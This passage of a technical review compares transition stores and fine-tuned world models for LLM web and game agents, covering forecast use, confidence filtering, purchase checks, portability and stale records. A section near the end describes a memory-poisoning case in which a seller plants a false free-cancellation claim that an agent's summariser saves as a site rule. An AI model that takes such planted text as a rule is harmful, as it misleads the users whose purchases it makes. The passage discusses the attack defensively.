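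Look-alike states weaken the store's advantage in detecting its own failures. The table compares three-step forecasts from a model that is right 80% of the time at each step with those from a store that covers 80% of steps. In the last column, one in ten of the records that the store finds belongs to a look-alike state. All of the figures are calculated and assume independent steps:

| Result of the forecast | Model | Store without look-alikes | Store with look-alikes |
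|---|---|---|---|
| Right at every step | 51% | 51% | 37% |
| Stops at a detected gap | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong without warning | 49% | 0% | 14% |

Adding the cart's contents to the search key would separate the two checkout visits, but each new detail makes matches rarer. Recording every page with five different carts would take up to five times as many records for the same coverage. The store can instead keep conflicting records, which requires fewer records. If it contains both an 80-dollar and a 160-dollar order for the same page and action, the agent has a warning that something hidden affects the result. A system that returns only the most common result would lose that warning.

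A fine-tuned model that reads the full history is more likely to get this example right, because the history contains both clicks on "Add to Cart". But if the second pair was left in the cart on an earlier visit, the history may not show it, and the model can make the same mistake as the experience store. The agent can check by opening the cart before it places the order.

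## Deciding when a forecast should change the action

A forecast helps an agent only if it leads to a better action than the agent would otherwise have taken. A correct forecast that confirms the agent's first choice doesn't change the outcome, and neither does a wrong one that the agent ignores. Forecast accuracy can therefore change without changing task success, and tests with perfect forecasts show how large the gap between them can be.

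### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a copy of the environment to use as a simulator. On each turn, the agent could either act in the real environment or try out actions in the copy, which always returned the true result and left the real environment unchanged. The four tasks were Frozen Lake, Sokoban, walking to a target in a 3D building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

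Qian and colleagues ran each model without the simulator, with the simulator as an option, and with instructions to simulate before every real action:

| Model | Success without simulator | Success, simulator optional | Success, simulator required | Tasks in which the agent used the optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
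| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | almost 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With the optional simulator, six models did worse, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. Many of these small changes probably have little to do with simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 navigation tasks, yet its results differed from the run without a simulator in 31% of them, with about as many gains as losses. The longer instructions or chance must explain nearly all of those differences, since each model attempted each task once per condition. It is safer to conclude that a perfect simulator gave no model a large gain overall.

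Requiring the simulator lowered success for every model, but some of the drop may have come from the turn limit, because each simulation used up one of the 15 turns allowed per task. GPT-4o-mini simulated about 12 times in an average episode of 14 turns, which left about two turns for real actions, compared with about nine without the simulator. Qian and colleagues write that the number of steps hardly differed between conditions, but in their own figures, episodes were three to six turns longer for every model when simulation was required.

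To find out why simulation failed, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of runs and label the main cause of each difference. Its labels agreed with human ones in 49 of 60 cases. The common failures were getting stuck in loops, planning repeatedly without acting, and misreading the simulated result. Agents also tended to test only the action they already favoured, so simulation could confirm their choice but seldom led them to a better one. Success was lower in episodes with more simulator calls, though agents may call the simulator more often when a task is hard.

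All nine models are now old. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and current agents may make better use of a simulator.

### When the agent has to read every forecast

An agent that chooses when to simulate can choose badly, so *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) removed that choice. At 1,590 points in ALFWorld games, a fixed planner received four candidate actions, each with a short note about its result, and the model rated each candidate from 1 to 9. Software that computes the shortest solution determined which action was best. Choosing at random would have picked the best action about 26% of the time.

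Only the notes changed between conditions:

| Note on each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True result, with newly seen objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| True result in full | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Giving the planner the true results of actions raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so it could use good forecasts. The model's own forecasts made almost no difference. Chen and Chen trace this mainly to errors about whether an action can be carried out. In one game, Llama-3.1-8B stood at a garbage can holding the CD it needed. Without forecasts, it rated taking the CD highest, at 7.34. It then forecast that "go to garbagecan 1" would reveal the CD, although the model was already at the can and the game would have replied "Nothing happens." This raised the useless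 move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the top choice. With the true result, the rating fell to 5.04.

For the two larger models, though, most of the gain from seeing true results came from newly revealed objects. Knowing only whether and how an action worked added about 2.5 points, and also seeing what it uncovered added nearly six more. No forecaster could reliably predict what is in a closed drawer, so a test that supplies true results overstates how much an accurate world model could help.

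A forecast helps more when its source has information the agent lacks. Forecasts written by Qwen3.8-27B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama's own forecasts lowered it slightly. This favours using a transition store or a fine-tuned world model over having the agent predict results from its general knowledge, although Chen and Chen tested neither a store nor a fine-tuned model.

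Over complete games, Qwen3.8-27B's own forecasts raised its success rate in 134 unfamiliar games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as when it received true results (88.8%). Yet the objects it imagined were there only 32% of the time. A note repeating what the agent had last seen at each place recovered two thirds of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from reminding the agent of its own history, which takes less computation than a forecast. The same effect may account for part of the gain in WebDreamer's tests, since removing its simulations also removed the text describing each candidate action.

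### Hiding doubtful forecasts

WorldEvolver, which predicts from stored transitions and rules, withholds forecasts that its model is unsure about. For a forecast of n tokens, where the model gave token i the probability pᵢ, the confidence score is

q = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

The score q is the geometric mean of the forecast's token probabilities. The agent receives the forecast only if q is at least a threshold τ. If the model gives 19 of a forecast's 20 tokens a probability of 1 and the last a probability of 0.5, q is 0.5^(1/20), or about 0.966. Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.999 or higher, so the filter would hide this forecast.

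The confidence score is a poor estimate of the chance that a forecast is right. Average confidence was 0.99 in ALFWorld and 0.98 in ScienceWorld, while the forecasts' average word overlap with the real observations was 0.76 and 0.61. Confidence is still somewhat useful for ranking forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of forecasts, the more confident one had the higher word overlap 66% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, where chance would give 50%. Because the games reuse the same few sentences, a model can also assign high confidence to the wording of a forecast that gets the fact wrong.

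Zhang and colleagues tested the filter with ReAct and with ReflAct, an agent that considers how its situation relates to the goal before it acts. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of five attempts:

| Model, game and agent | No world model | Forecasts without the filter | Forecasts with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld, ReAct | 23.88% | 24.63% | 26.12% |
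| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld, ReflAct | 26.12% | 24.63% | 27.61% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld, ReAct | 44.44% | 46.67% | 52.22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 42.22% | 48.89% | 50.00% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld, ReAct | 49.25% | 43.28% | 50.75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld, ReflAct | 50.00% | 44.78% | 47.01% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld, ReAct | 65.56% | 62.22% | 63.33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 60.00% | 62.22% | 63.33% |

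Filtered forecasts beat no forecasts in all four settings with Gemma-4-26B, but in only two with GPT-5.4-mini. The confidence intervals overlap in every setting, so none of the individual gains is certain.

Summed over its four settings, Gemma-4-26B solved 145 tasks without forecasts, 152 with unfiltered forecasts and 164 with filtered ones. GPT-5.4-mini's totals were 246, 230 and 245. With the stronger model, the filter therefore recovered almost all the tasks lost to unfiltered forecasts but gave no gain over using no world model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts mostly contained information GPT-5.4-mini already had.

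### Why better forecasts changed so little

Prediction accuracy and task success can be only weakly linked, as clearing WorldEvolver's memory shows. In ScienceWorld, emptying the memory before each trajectory cut Gemma-4-26B's exact match from 51.55% to 20.70%. When Zhang and colleagues emptied it before each planning task, without the confidence filter, success fell by only 1.1 percentage points with either agent.

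One reason is that agents rarely acted on the forecasts. In the runs with the filter, Gemma-4-26B changed its drafted action at 12.5% to 16.7% of the steps where it saw a forecast in ScienceWorld, and at 5.3% to 9.0% in ALFWorld. At the other steps, it would have done the same thing whether the forecast was right or wrong. Even after a bad change, the agent saw the real result and could often correct course.

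The two tests also cleared the memory at different points. The planning test kept it across all five attempts at a task, so later attempts could draw on earlier ones, which the prediction test did not allow. The unfiltered forecasts had also added little. With ReAct, they had raised ScienceWorld success by only two tasks out of 90, so worse forecasts had little gain to undo.

Accuracy still matters. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, an agent can recover from most mistakes and can still complete a task after dozens of useless moves. When an agent makes a purchase, however, it can't correct the mistake afterwards.

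### Checking a purchase before making it

The survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes between world models that simulate several options for an agent to choose from and those that verify one action the agent has already proposed. Verification suits WebShop's "Buy" button, since clicking it ends the episode.

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents test each purchase in the fine-tuned world model first. The model predicts the next page and whether the task has succeeded. If it predicted success, the agent bought the product, and otherwise it went on shopping. The researchers varied how many such checks an agent could make:

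| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
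| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Allowing two to ten checks helped every agent. Allowing 50 often helped less, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best with 50. The average gain fell from 4.6 points with two checks to 3.5 with 50, entirely because of GPT-4-turbo. Without that model, the average gain stays between 2.7 and 3.3 points at every limit. The evidence for limiting agents to a few checks is therefore modest, although nothing suggests that an agent needs many.

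Li and colleagues think that repeated checks fill the agent's history with imagined results and push the agent into behaviour that was absent from the world model's training data. Retrying until the model approves an action could also do harm, because each bad purchase the agent proposes is another chance for the model to approve one by mistake.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Diplomacy, a board game in which players move at the same time. An agent sampled several candidate orders, and a language model predicted the board after each one. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidate orders, but the real gain did not.

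A check can also be accurate and still improve the results only slightly. Suppose that 30% of an agent's proposed purchases are right, and that the verifier approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the purchases it approves, 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, will be right. That is more than double the original share, a far larger improvement than the gains in the table. But a rejection only rules out one product. The agent still has to find a better one, and an agent that shops poorly may never do so.

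WebShop makes the check easier than it would be in a real shop, because the environment scores each purchase and the world model can learn to predict that score. A real shop confirms the order whether or not the sneakers are waterproof. So a developer would need examples of good and bad purchases, or a separate step that compares the product with the customer's request.

### Letting the agent choose how far to look

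A system can choose the horizon at each step instead of fixing it. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In the training-free version, the agent reads the task and the current state and picks a horizon K, which can be zero. The agent and a world model then write a rollout of K steps, and the agent reviews it for progress and problems before choosing its real action.

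The trained version learns which horizon to pick. For each step of an expert's trajectory, it tries every allowed K and keeps the one with the highest

log p(a\* | s, rollout of K steps) − λK

where a\* is the expert's action, p is the probability the agent gives to it, and λ is a penalty for each imagined step. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 without a rollout, 0.50 after one imagined step and 0.55 after two. The scores are −1.20, −0.89 and −1.00, so the best horizon is one. The second step helps, but not enough to pay for itself. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the choice of horizon and the choice of action, again with a charge for each imagined step.

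With Qwen3-8B, the results on 140 ALFWorld tasks were:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no look-ahead | 19.3% |
| Several candidate actions, no world model, similar compute | 36.4% |
| *Imagine-then-Plan*, training-free version | 41.4% |
| Best other trained agent | 82.1% |
| *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained version | 88.6% |

The second row is the most useful comparison for the training-free version. Using similar compute to compare candidate actions produced most of the improvement over ReAct, and the agent solved seven more tasks with rollouts. Reinforcement learning mattered a great deal for the trained version, whose success rate was only 71.4% without it.

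Choosing the horizon at each step also achieved higher success with fewer tokens than fixed or random horizons. When Liu and colleagues fixed the horizon, success peaked at three steps, even though the predicted facts became less accurate with each step. This matches R-WoM's best horizon on OSWorld and WebArena. The trained system was still slow. A typical decision took 14 seconds, more than half of it spent on imagining.

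### Was the training-free version really training-free?

*Imagine-then-Plan* did badly in the WorldEvolver experiments. With Gemma-4-26B, its training-free version predicted 1.46% of ALFWorld observations exactly, compared with 3.60% for a plain prompt. In ScienceWorld, it lowered ReAct's success rate from 44.44% to 34.44%.

The term "training-free" hides an important difference between the two papers. Liu and colleagues don't train the agent in this version, but they do fine-tune its world model on expert demonstrations and further trajectories from the environment. Zhang and colleagues use an ordinary frozen model without that fine-tuning. They also have the world model set the horizon, which the agent sets in the original.

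Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the missing training matters. When they replaced their fine-tuned world model with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model not trained on the environment, the training-free version succeeded noticeably less often. The weak scores are therefore fair evidence about prompting a frozen model to imagine several steps, but they are not a test of *Imagine-then-Plan* as designed. Nobody has separated the effect of the missing training from the effect of choosing the horizon differently.

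The same point weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that the training-free version's lead over ReAct comes entirely from look-ahead. Their world model had learned from ALFWorld demonstrations and ReAct had not, so some of the lead may come from that extra knowledge.

### When to look, how far, and when to ignore the result

Before predicting what an action will do, an agent should check whether it knows enough about the present. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* illustrates this with a car changing lanes. A world model that can't see the blind spot may predict a safe lane change when the agent should look first. If there is a 10% chance of a car in the blind spot, five predicted futures would all be safe 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the agent could easily miss the danger. In the paper's tests on text games, agents did better when they could ask what was still uncertain about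 the current state.

How much confidence a forecast needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a forecast recommends an action that gains G if the forecast is right and loses L if it is wrong, compared with doing nothing. If the forecast is right with probability p, the action is worth taking only when pG > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong click does as much harm as a right one does good, p has to exceed 0.5, but if a wrong order does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, p has to exceed 0.9. WorldEvolver applies the same threshold to every action in a game, whether it opens a drawer or ends the task. Its q can't be used as p either. To estimate p, a developer would have to group past forecasts by confidence and count how many in each group were right about the outcome that mattered.

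No study has tested a complete procedure for these decisions, but the evidence supports the following one:

1. **Look at the present first.** If a safe action can reveal a missing fact, such as what is in the cart, take it. Repeat what the agent has already seen at each place it might go, since that reminder may provide much of the benefit of a forecast.
2. **Skip the forecast for cheap, reversible steps.** The real result of a search or a menu click is more reliable than a prediction. Look ahead when the action is hard to undo, or when several candidates seem about equally good and trying them for real would be costly.
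3. **Compare alternatives.** Forecast the results of a few different actions, including the option of not acting yet. For each one, predict whether the action will work at all before predicting the details of the next page.
4. **Start with one step.** Go to two or three only if the benefit appears later, as when a menu leads to a report, and only if tests on that site show that the world model is still accurate at that depth.
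5. **Discard forecasts with weak support.** Ignore a forecast if the store has no relevant record, if it contradicts what the agent has seen, or if its estimated chance of being right falls below L/(G + L).
6. **Do not treat a discarded forecast as permission.** For a reversible action, the agent can go back to its own first choice. For a purchase or a deletion, it should stop and ask a person.
7. **Limit repeated checks.** After two to four rejections of an irreversible action, the agent should report the problem to the user instead of proposing more until the world model approves one.
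8. **Measure the effect on decisions.** Run the same agent with and without forecasts, and record how often a forecast changed the action and whether the change helped. If forecasts rarely change anything, a more accurate world model is unlikely to be worth its cost.

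## Moving to a new site, a new model or a changed environment

The claim that WebATLAS moves easily to new websites and new models has had little testing. Cheng and colleagues ran it with only one backbone model, Claude Sonnet 4, and only on WebArena's websites, which they explored beforehand. They left tests of changes to a site's interface for future work. A new model, a new site and a redesigned site place different demands on an agent, and stored experience does not handle all three equally well.

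### A new backbone model

A transition store is text, so any language model can read it, whereas fine-tuned weights work only in the model that the developer trained. But some models make much better use of the same records than others. The WorldEvolver tests show this well, because Zhang and colleagues replayed the same recorded games for three models. Each model therefore had the same past transitions to retrieve. The table shows exact match in ALFWorld:

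| Model | No memory | Past transitions only | Past transitions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6% | 34.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 3.6% | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.7% | 56.3% | 56.4% |

All three models scored below 4% without memory, and adding the same transitions raised the weakest model's score by 33 points and the strongest's by 54. The gap between models was wider in ScienceWorld, with full scores of 29.8%, 51.6% and 62.0%. The last column is a less direct test of portability because each model wrote its own rules, and the results may differ if one model uses another's.

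WorldEvolver's confidence filter is harder to move to a new model than its records are, because it needs the probability of each token in a forecast. Zhang and colleagues note that some closed models do not provide these probabilities. With those models, a developer would have to estimate confidence another way, for example by asking for the same forecast several times and checking whether the answers agree.

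R-WoM is a closer test of moving a store between models, because its tutorials were written before any of the models read them. Mei and colleagues ran it on OSWorld with three generations of Claude Sonnet. In one test, the agent used tutorials that a language model had written from recorded trajectories. In another, it apparently used the published tutorials, since two of the Sonnet 3.7 scores are identical to those from the main test on tasks with published tutorials.

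| Tutorials and method | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from trajectories: agent alone | 32.25% | 35.82% | 45.83% |
| Written from trajectories: R-WoM | 35.71% | 39.28% | 49.29% |
| Published: agent alone | 29.40% | 48.24% | 59.12% |
| Published: R-WoM | 39.13% | 56.73% | 67.84% |

With the published tutorials, R-WoM added 8.5 to 9.7 points for every model, so the store still helped stronger models. WorldEvolver's forecasts, by contrast, gave GPT-5.4-mini almost no benefit. This may be because a strong model can guess most of what happens in a simulated kitchen but lacks some of the facts in a manual for a desktop program.

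When R-WoM used tutorials written from trajectories, its gain over the agent alone was exactly 3.46 points with all three models. All four methods in that test also improved by exactly 3.57 points from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Independent runs would almost never produce such a pattern, so the results with published tutorials are better evidence that R-WoM carries over to newer models.

### A new agent with the same world model

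A fine-tuned world model can also keep working when the agent's backbone changes, if the two are separate models. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen2.5-7B model per environment to simulate the results of actions for seven agents. They trained these models only on trajectories from GPT-4o, but the models worked about as well for several other agents. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the consistency ratio in the three text games was between 0.88 and 1.07.

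GPT-4o-mini did worse, with ratios of 0.70 in ScienceWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and only 0.16 in WebShop, where its success rate fell from 6.0% in the real shop to 1.0% when Li and colleagues replayed its simulated plans. They attribute this to poor coverage, since a weak agent often takes actions that have little to do with its task, and GPT-4o's trajectories contain few examples of what follows such actions.

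To test whether more varied data would help, they trained two world models for ScienceWorld on 4,000 trajectories each. One set came entirely from GPT-4o. The other had 1,000 trajectories each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The published percentages match a test of 195 tasks, so the table converts the success of replayed plans into numbers of tasks:

| Agent | In the mixed training data? | Replayed plans that worked, GPT-4o data | Replayed plans that worked, mixed data | Consistency ratio |
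|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 12 | 20 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | No | 76 | 83 | 1.06 → 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71 | 71 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 101 | 89 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 116 | 117 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 112 | 97 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

Li and colleagues emphasise GPT-4o-mini's large improvement, which amounts to eight tasks. Across the four agents missing from the mixed data, the number of successful replays rose only from 260 to 263, because Gemini's losses cancelled most of the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15 tasks even though a quarter of the mixed data came from it. Mixed data therefore made the world model more reliable for the weakest agent but not for agents in general. A developer who expects to change agents should retest the world model with each new one.

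If a developer replaces the world model's own backbone, the old weights can't be reused. Li and colleagues' similar results with Qwen and Llama suggest that the recorded transitions can still train the replacement. Keeping the recordings therefore makes a fine-tuned system almost as easy to move to a new model as a store of experience, though it needs another training run.

### A new site

Stored experience contains no information about a site that no one has explored. WebATLAS explores a site before working on it, while WorldEvolver fills its memory as it works, so WorldEvolver's early forecasts rest on little evidence.

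Some records can still help in a new place if they leave out local details. Mei and colleagues had a language model write tutorials from trajectories and instructed it to replace specifics with general descriptions, such as "readme.txt" with "a .txt format file" and particular spreadsheet cells with a general formula. Each tutorial covers a skill of three to six actions, and a second prompt merges skills that do the same thing. None of the source trajectories came from the test tasks, so any benefit from the tutorials came from general knowledge about how programs work. But an agent cannot use that knowledge to determine which menu on an unfamiliar site contains the sales report.

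Fine-tuned world models can carry knowledge of rules to new surroundings. Li and colleagues tested theirs in ALFWorld houses that the training data did not include:

| ALFWorld test, Qwen world model | Agents' ordinary success | Success of replayed plans | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Familiar room types, new layouts | 53.6% | 50.6% | 0.94 |
| Unfamiliar room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.6% | 0.96 |

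The world model was about as reliable in the new houses as in the standard test, so it had evidently learned how fridges and drawers behave and not just memorised particular kitchens. But it was again given the contents of every closed container at the start, and the commands and the wording of replies stayed the same. A new website is a harder test, because its buttons, rules and messages may all differ and its database can't be put in the prompt.

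Joint training is one way to prepare a model for more variety. Li and colleagues trained single models on 1,000 trajectories from each of three, four or five environments and compared them with models trained on 1,000 trajectories from one environment. The joint models were usually more accurate, especially in TextWorld and WebShop. The exception was StableToolBench, the set of single software calls, where separate training worked better.

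That gain comes from extra data as much as from variety, because each joint model trained on three to five times as many trajectories in total. Li and colleagues tested every joint model in an environment it had trained on. The experiment therefore supports adding other sites' recordings when a developer has only a few from the new one, but it does not show that a model can predict a site absent from its training data. The much broader Qwen-AgentWorld still needed a detailed description of each new system to simulate it well.

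### Learning from the first few steps

A world model can also adapt to a new place by reading what has happened there so far. Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose IMPLEMENT, which combines a frozen language model with a small world model, in *Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents*. The world model turns raw images of a room into a list of objects and their states, then predicts how the list would change after a proposed action. The language model proposes actions, reads the predicted futures and revises its choice.

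The world model samples several predictions to account for objects that are out of view. If a mug might be in either of two cupboards, the agent can compare its options under both possibilities.

The method for adapting is meta in-context learning, which trains a model to predict what comes next from a history of recent interactions. A model trained this way can refine its predictions in an unfamiliar house as the history grows, with no change to its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning instead teaches a model the rules of the environments in its training data. In ALFWorld, Song and colleagues report consistent advantages over fine-tuned agents and over methods that use more computation at run time.

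IMPLEMENT needs training beforehand, like a fine-tuned model, but takes in new evidence as input, like a transition store. That makes it a promising design for new surroundings, although a household simulator is far more uniform than the web.

*World Model Implanting for Test-time Adaptation of Embodied Agents* (2025) describes another combination, in which an agent keeps a library of world models for different domains. In a new domain, it retrieves the most relevant models and uses a trained connecting layer to combine their knowledge with a language model's. The method did well in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulator, with few or no examples from the new domain. It depends on the library containing a model similar enough to the new domain to be useful.

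### What happens when a site changes

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) measure the effect of an interface change most directly. They let agents build up stored knowledge on version 15.7 of GitLab, the code-hosting software in WebArena. They then froze that knowledge, moved the agents to versions 16.11 and 18.9, and compared them with agents that had learned on the new version from the start.

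Agents with ordinary persistent memory did 10.6 to 14.4 percentage points worse with the old knowledge than with fresh knowledge. The study's own system, SKILL.nb, did 1.7 points worse on version 16.11 and 0.6 points better on version 18.9. A system that checks its knowledge before using it can therefore avoid most of the loss.

SKILL.nb stores a workflow as a series of steps. Each step has a short statement of its purpose, a procedure in plain language and, if past runs support it, program code. Checks before and after the step test whether the page looks as expected. If a check fails, the system drops the code for that step and follows the written procedure instead, or works from the purpose alone. When a page changes, the code is the part most likely to break, while the purpose usually stays valid.

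Ishmam and Marino (2026) also found that detailed knowledge becomes outdated sooner than general knowledge. *TimeWarp* rebuilds an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, modelled on different eras of web design. The content and the 231 goals stay the same across versions, so any change in an agent's success comes from the interface. Agents that read the page as text became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version, and agents that relied on screenshots were more vulnerable to changes in general.

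They trained on all the versions without paying people to record each one. People corrected a written plan for each goal on one version of the site, and a teacher agent then carried out the same plan on the others. A plan such as "find the article, then check its publication date" still worked after the redesigns, but a recorded sequence of clicks did not. The method produced 757 successful trajectories from 768 training tasks, and training on them raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent from 20.4% to 37.7%.

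Both studies tested agents and their procedures, not predictions. No published experiment seems to have measured how much accuracy a transition store or a fine-tuned world model loses when its site is redesigned. Training on a single version of a site proved fragile, and fine-tuned world models may have the same weakness because they learn the exact text of pages, which a redesign is likely to change.

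### How an agent can notice that a record is out of date

An agent that predicts the result of an action can compare its prediction with what happens. If the store contains "clicking Reports opens a menu" and the click now opens a full page, the record is probably out of date. The comparison takes little extra work, since the agent reads the new page anyway.

A mismatch is stronger evidence that a site has changed when the forecast came from a stored record than when a fine-tuned model generated it. Suppose that 2% of a site's pages have changed and that every changed page produces a mismatch. A fine-tuned model with 79% accuracy, as on WebShop, also gets 21% of the unchanged pages wrong, so only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.21), or about 9%, of its mismatches come from changes to the site. If a store's records are right for 98% of unchanged pages, about half of its mismatches come from changes.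 These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a developer should not retrain a model or delete a record after a single mismatch.

Checking forecasts has two weaknesses. First, the agent learns that a record is stale only by taking the action, which is too late if the action was placing an order. Second, it never tests stored warnings, because it avoids the actions they cover. For example, WebATLAS has a rule that the admin portal cannot export tables to CSV. If the shop adds an export button, an agent that trusts the rule will not click it and so will not learn that the rule is outdated. Warnings therefore need an expiry date or an occasional test on a safe copy of the site.

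Some changes are visible before the agent acts. *MobiAgent* (2025) describes a system for phone apps that stores successful taps and repeats them later. Before each repeat, a small vision model checks whether the content at that place on the screen is still the same. If it has changed, the system discards the stored tap. This check prevents taps on the wrong item, but it would not catch a "Buy" button that looks the same and no longer opens a confirmation page.

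A developer also needs a comparison without stale records to find out whether they cause errors. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) describes such a test, which compares runs with and without a stored procedure on short, artificial web tasks. An error counts as memory-related only if it appears with the procedure and not without it. The GitLab experiment compared old knowledge with fresh knowledge, so its losses alone do not show whether the old knowledge was worse than none.

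### Replacing a record or retraining a model

Once a developer knows that a stored record is stale, a single edit can fix it. The agent replaces the old transition with the new one, which it uses on the next visit. A person can also read the entry and see what changed.

A fine-tuned model has no separate entry to edit. All its predictions share the same weights, so training it on a new checkout page can also alter what it predicts for search results. Zhang and colleagues give reasons not to retrain after every mistake, including catastrophic forgetting (the model loses something it had learned), over-editing (a correction spreads to cases it should leave alone) and the computation required.

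Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, but only if they kept the old transitions and know which ones are still accurate. Even a team that relies on fine-tuning therefore benefits from a dated, searchable record of what it trained on.

Agents can also lose working knowledge when they update a store. El Hattami and colleagues tested agents with persistent memory over repeated use and let them repair their stored knowledge after failures. The repairs caused regressions, in which something that had worked stopped working, at rates of 15.0% to 17.0%. The rate for SKILL.nb was 4.2%, because it accepts a change only after testing it and keeps earlier versions to return to. Keeping knowledge in text makes errors easier to undo only if the system keeps the old text.

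WorldEvolver adds each new transition but never removes old ones. After a redesign, the old and new results of a click get the same similarity score, because the score depends only on the action. The model may then read four outdated records beside one current one. A rule that many observations confirmed before the redesign also stays in use until enough contradictions cancel out those observations. A developer could fix both problems by dating the entries and giving recent evidence more weight.

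### Wrong and planted records

A wrong record can do more damage than a missing one, because the agent treats it as evidence. In Ren and colleagues' test, false rules made WorldMind do worse than an agent with no store. El Hattami and colleagues warn that when a system adds lessons without checking them, a single bad update can silently corrupt the agent's later behaviour.

Someone could also plant a false record. Suppose a seller adds a line to a product description saying that customers can cancel any order on the site for free. A language model that summarises the explorer's visits might save this as a rule about the site. The agent would then treat every purchase there as reversible, including those from other sellers, and the rule would remain stored after the seller deleted the line. Ren and colleagues' experiment used random replacements, so a false rule written to trigger a particular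 action could do more harm than their results suggest.

A store can limit this risk by recording the source of each entry and separating what a page claims from what an action did. For example, the entry "The description says that cancellation is free" is accurate even if the claim is false. The agent should not be less cautious about a purchase based only on such a claim.

The same line could enter the training data of a fine-tuned model. Finding it would be harder, because a developer cannot list what a network has learned, and removing it would require retraining without the bad examples. A model trained on thousands of transitions may be less sensitive to one false record than an agent that retrieves five, but none of these experiments tests that.

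### An illustrative break-even sum

Fine-tuning costs more at the start, while a store costs more at each step because the model has to read the retrieved records. If C_f is the cost of collecting transitions and fine-tuning, C_s is the cost of exploring for a store, and e is the store's extra cost per action, the two approaches cost the same after

n = (C_f − C_s) / e

actions. The following sum is illustrative. It combines figures from different experiments with assumed prices, and it treats the two approaches as equally accurate.

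- Tokens cost 1 dollar per million. A recorded step takes 23,000 tokens, as with the explorers with personas.
- The store needs 300 recorded steps, which cost about 7 dollars.
- The agent compares four actions at each step, and the model reads five records of 300 tokens for each. That is 6,000 extra tokens, or 0.6 cents per action.
- The small fine-tuning set has 2,560 transitions, the most that Ashok and colleagues used when they compared amounts of data. The large one has 20,000 trajectories of ten steps, about where accuracy levelled off in the text games.
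- Fine-tuning costs 10 dollars for the small set and 100 dollars for the large one.

| Training data | Collection | Fine-tuning | Break-even point | Time at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 transitions, collected specially | 59 dollars | 10 dollars | About 10,300 actions | 3.4 months |
| 200,000 transitions, collected specially | 4,600 dollars | 100 dollars | About 782,000 actions | 21 years |
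| 2,560 transitions from ordinary use, shared with the store | 0 dollars | 10 dollars | About 1,700 actions | 17 days |

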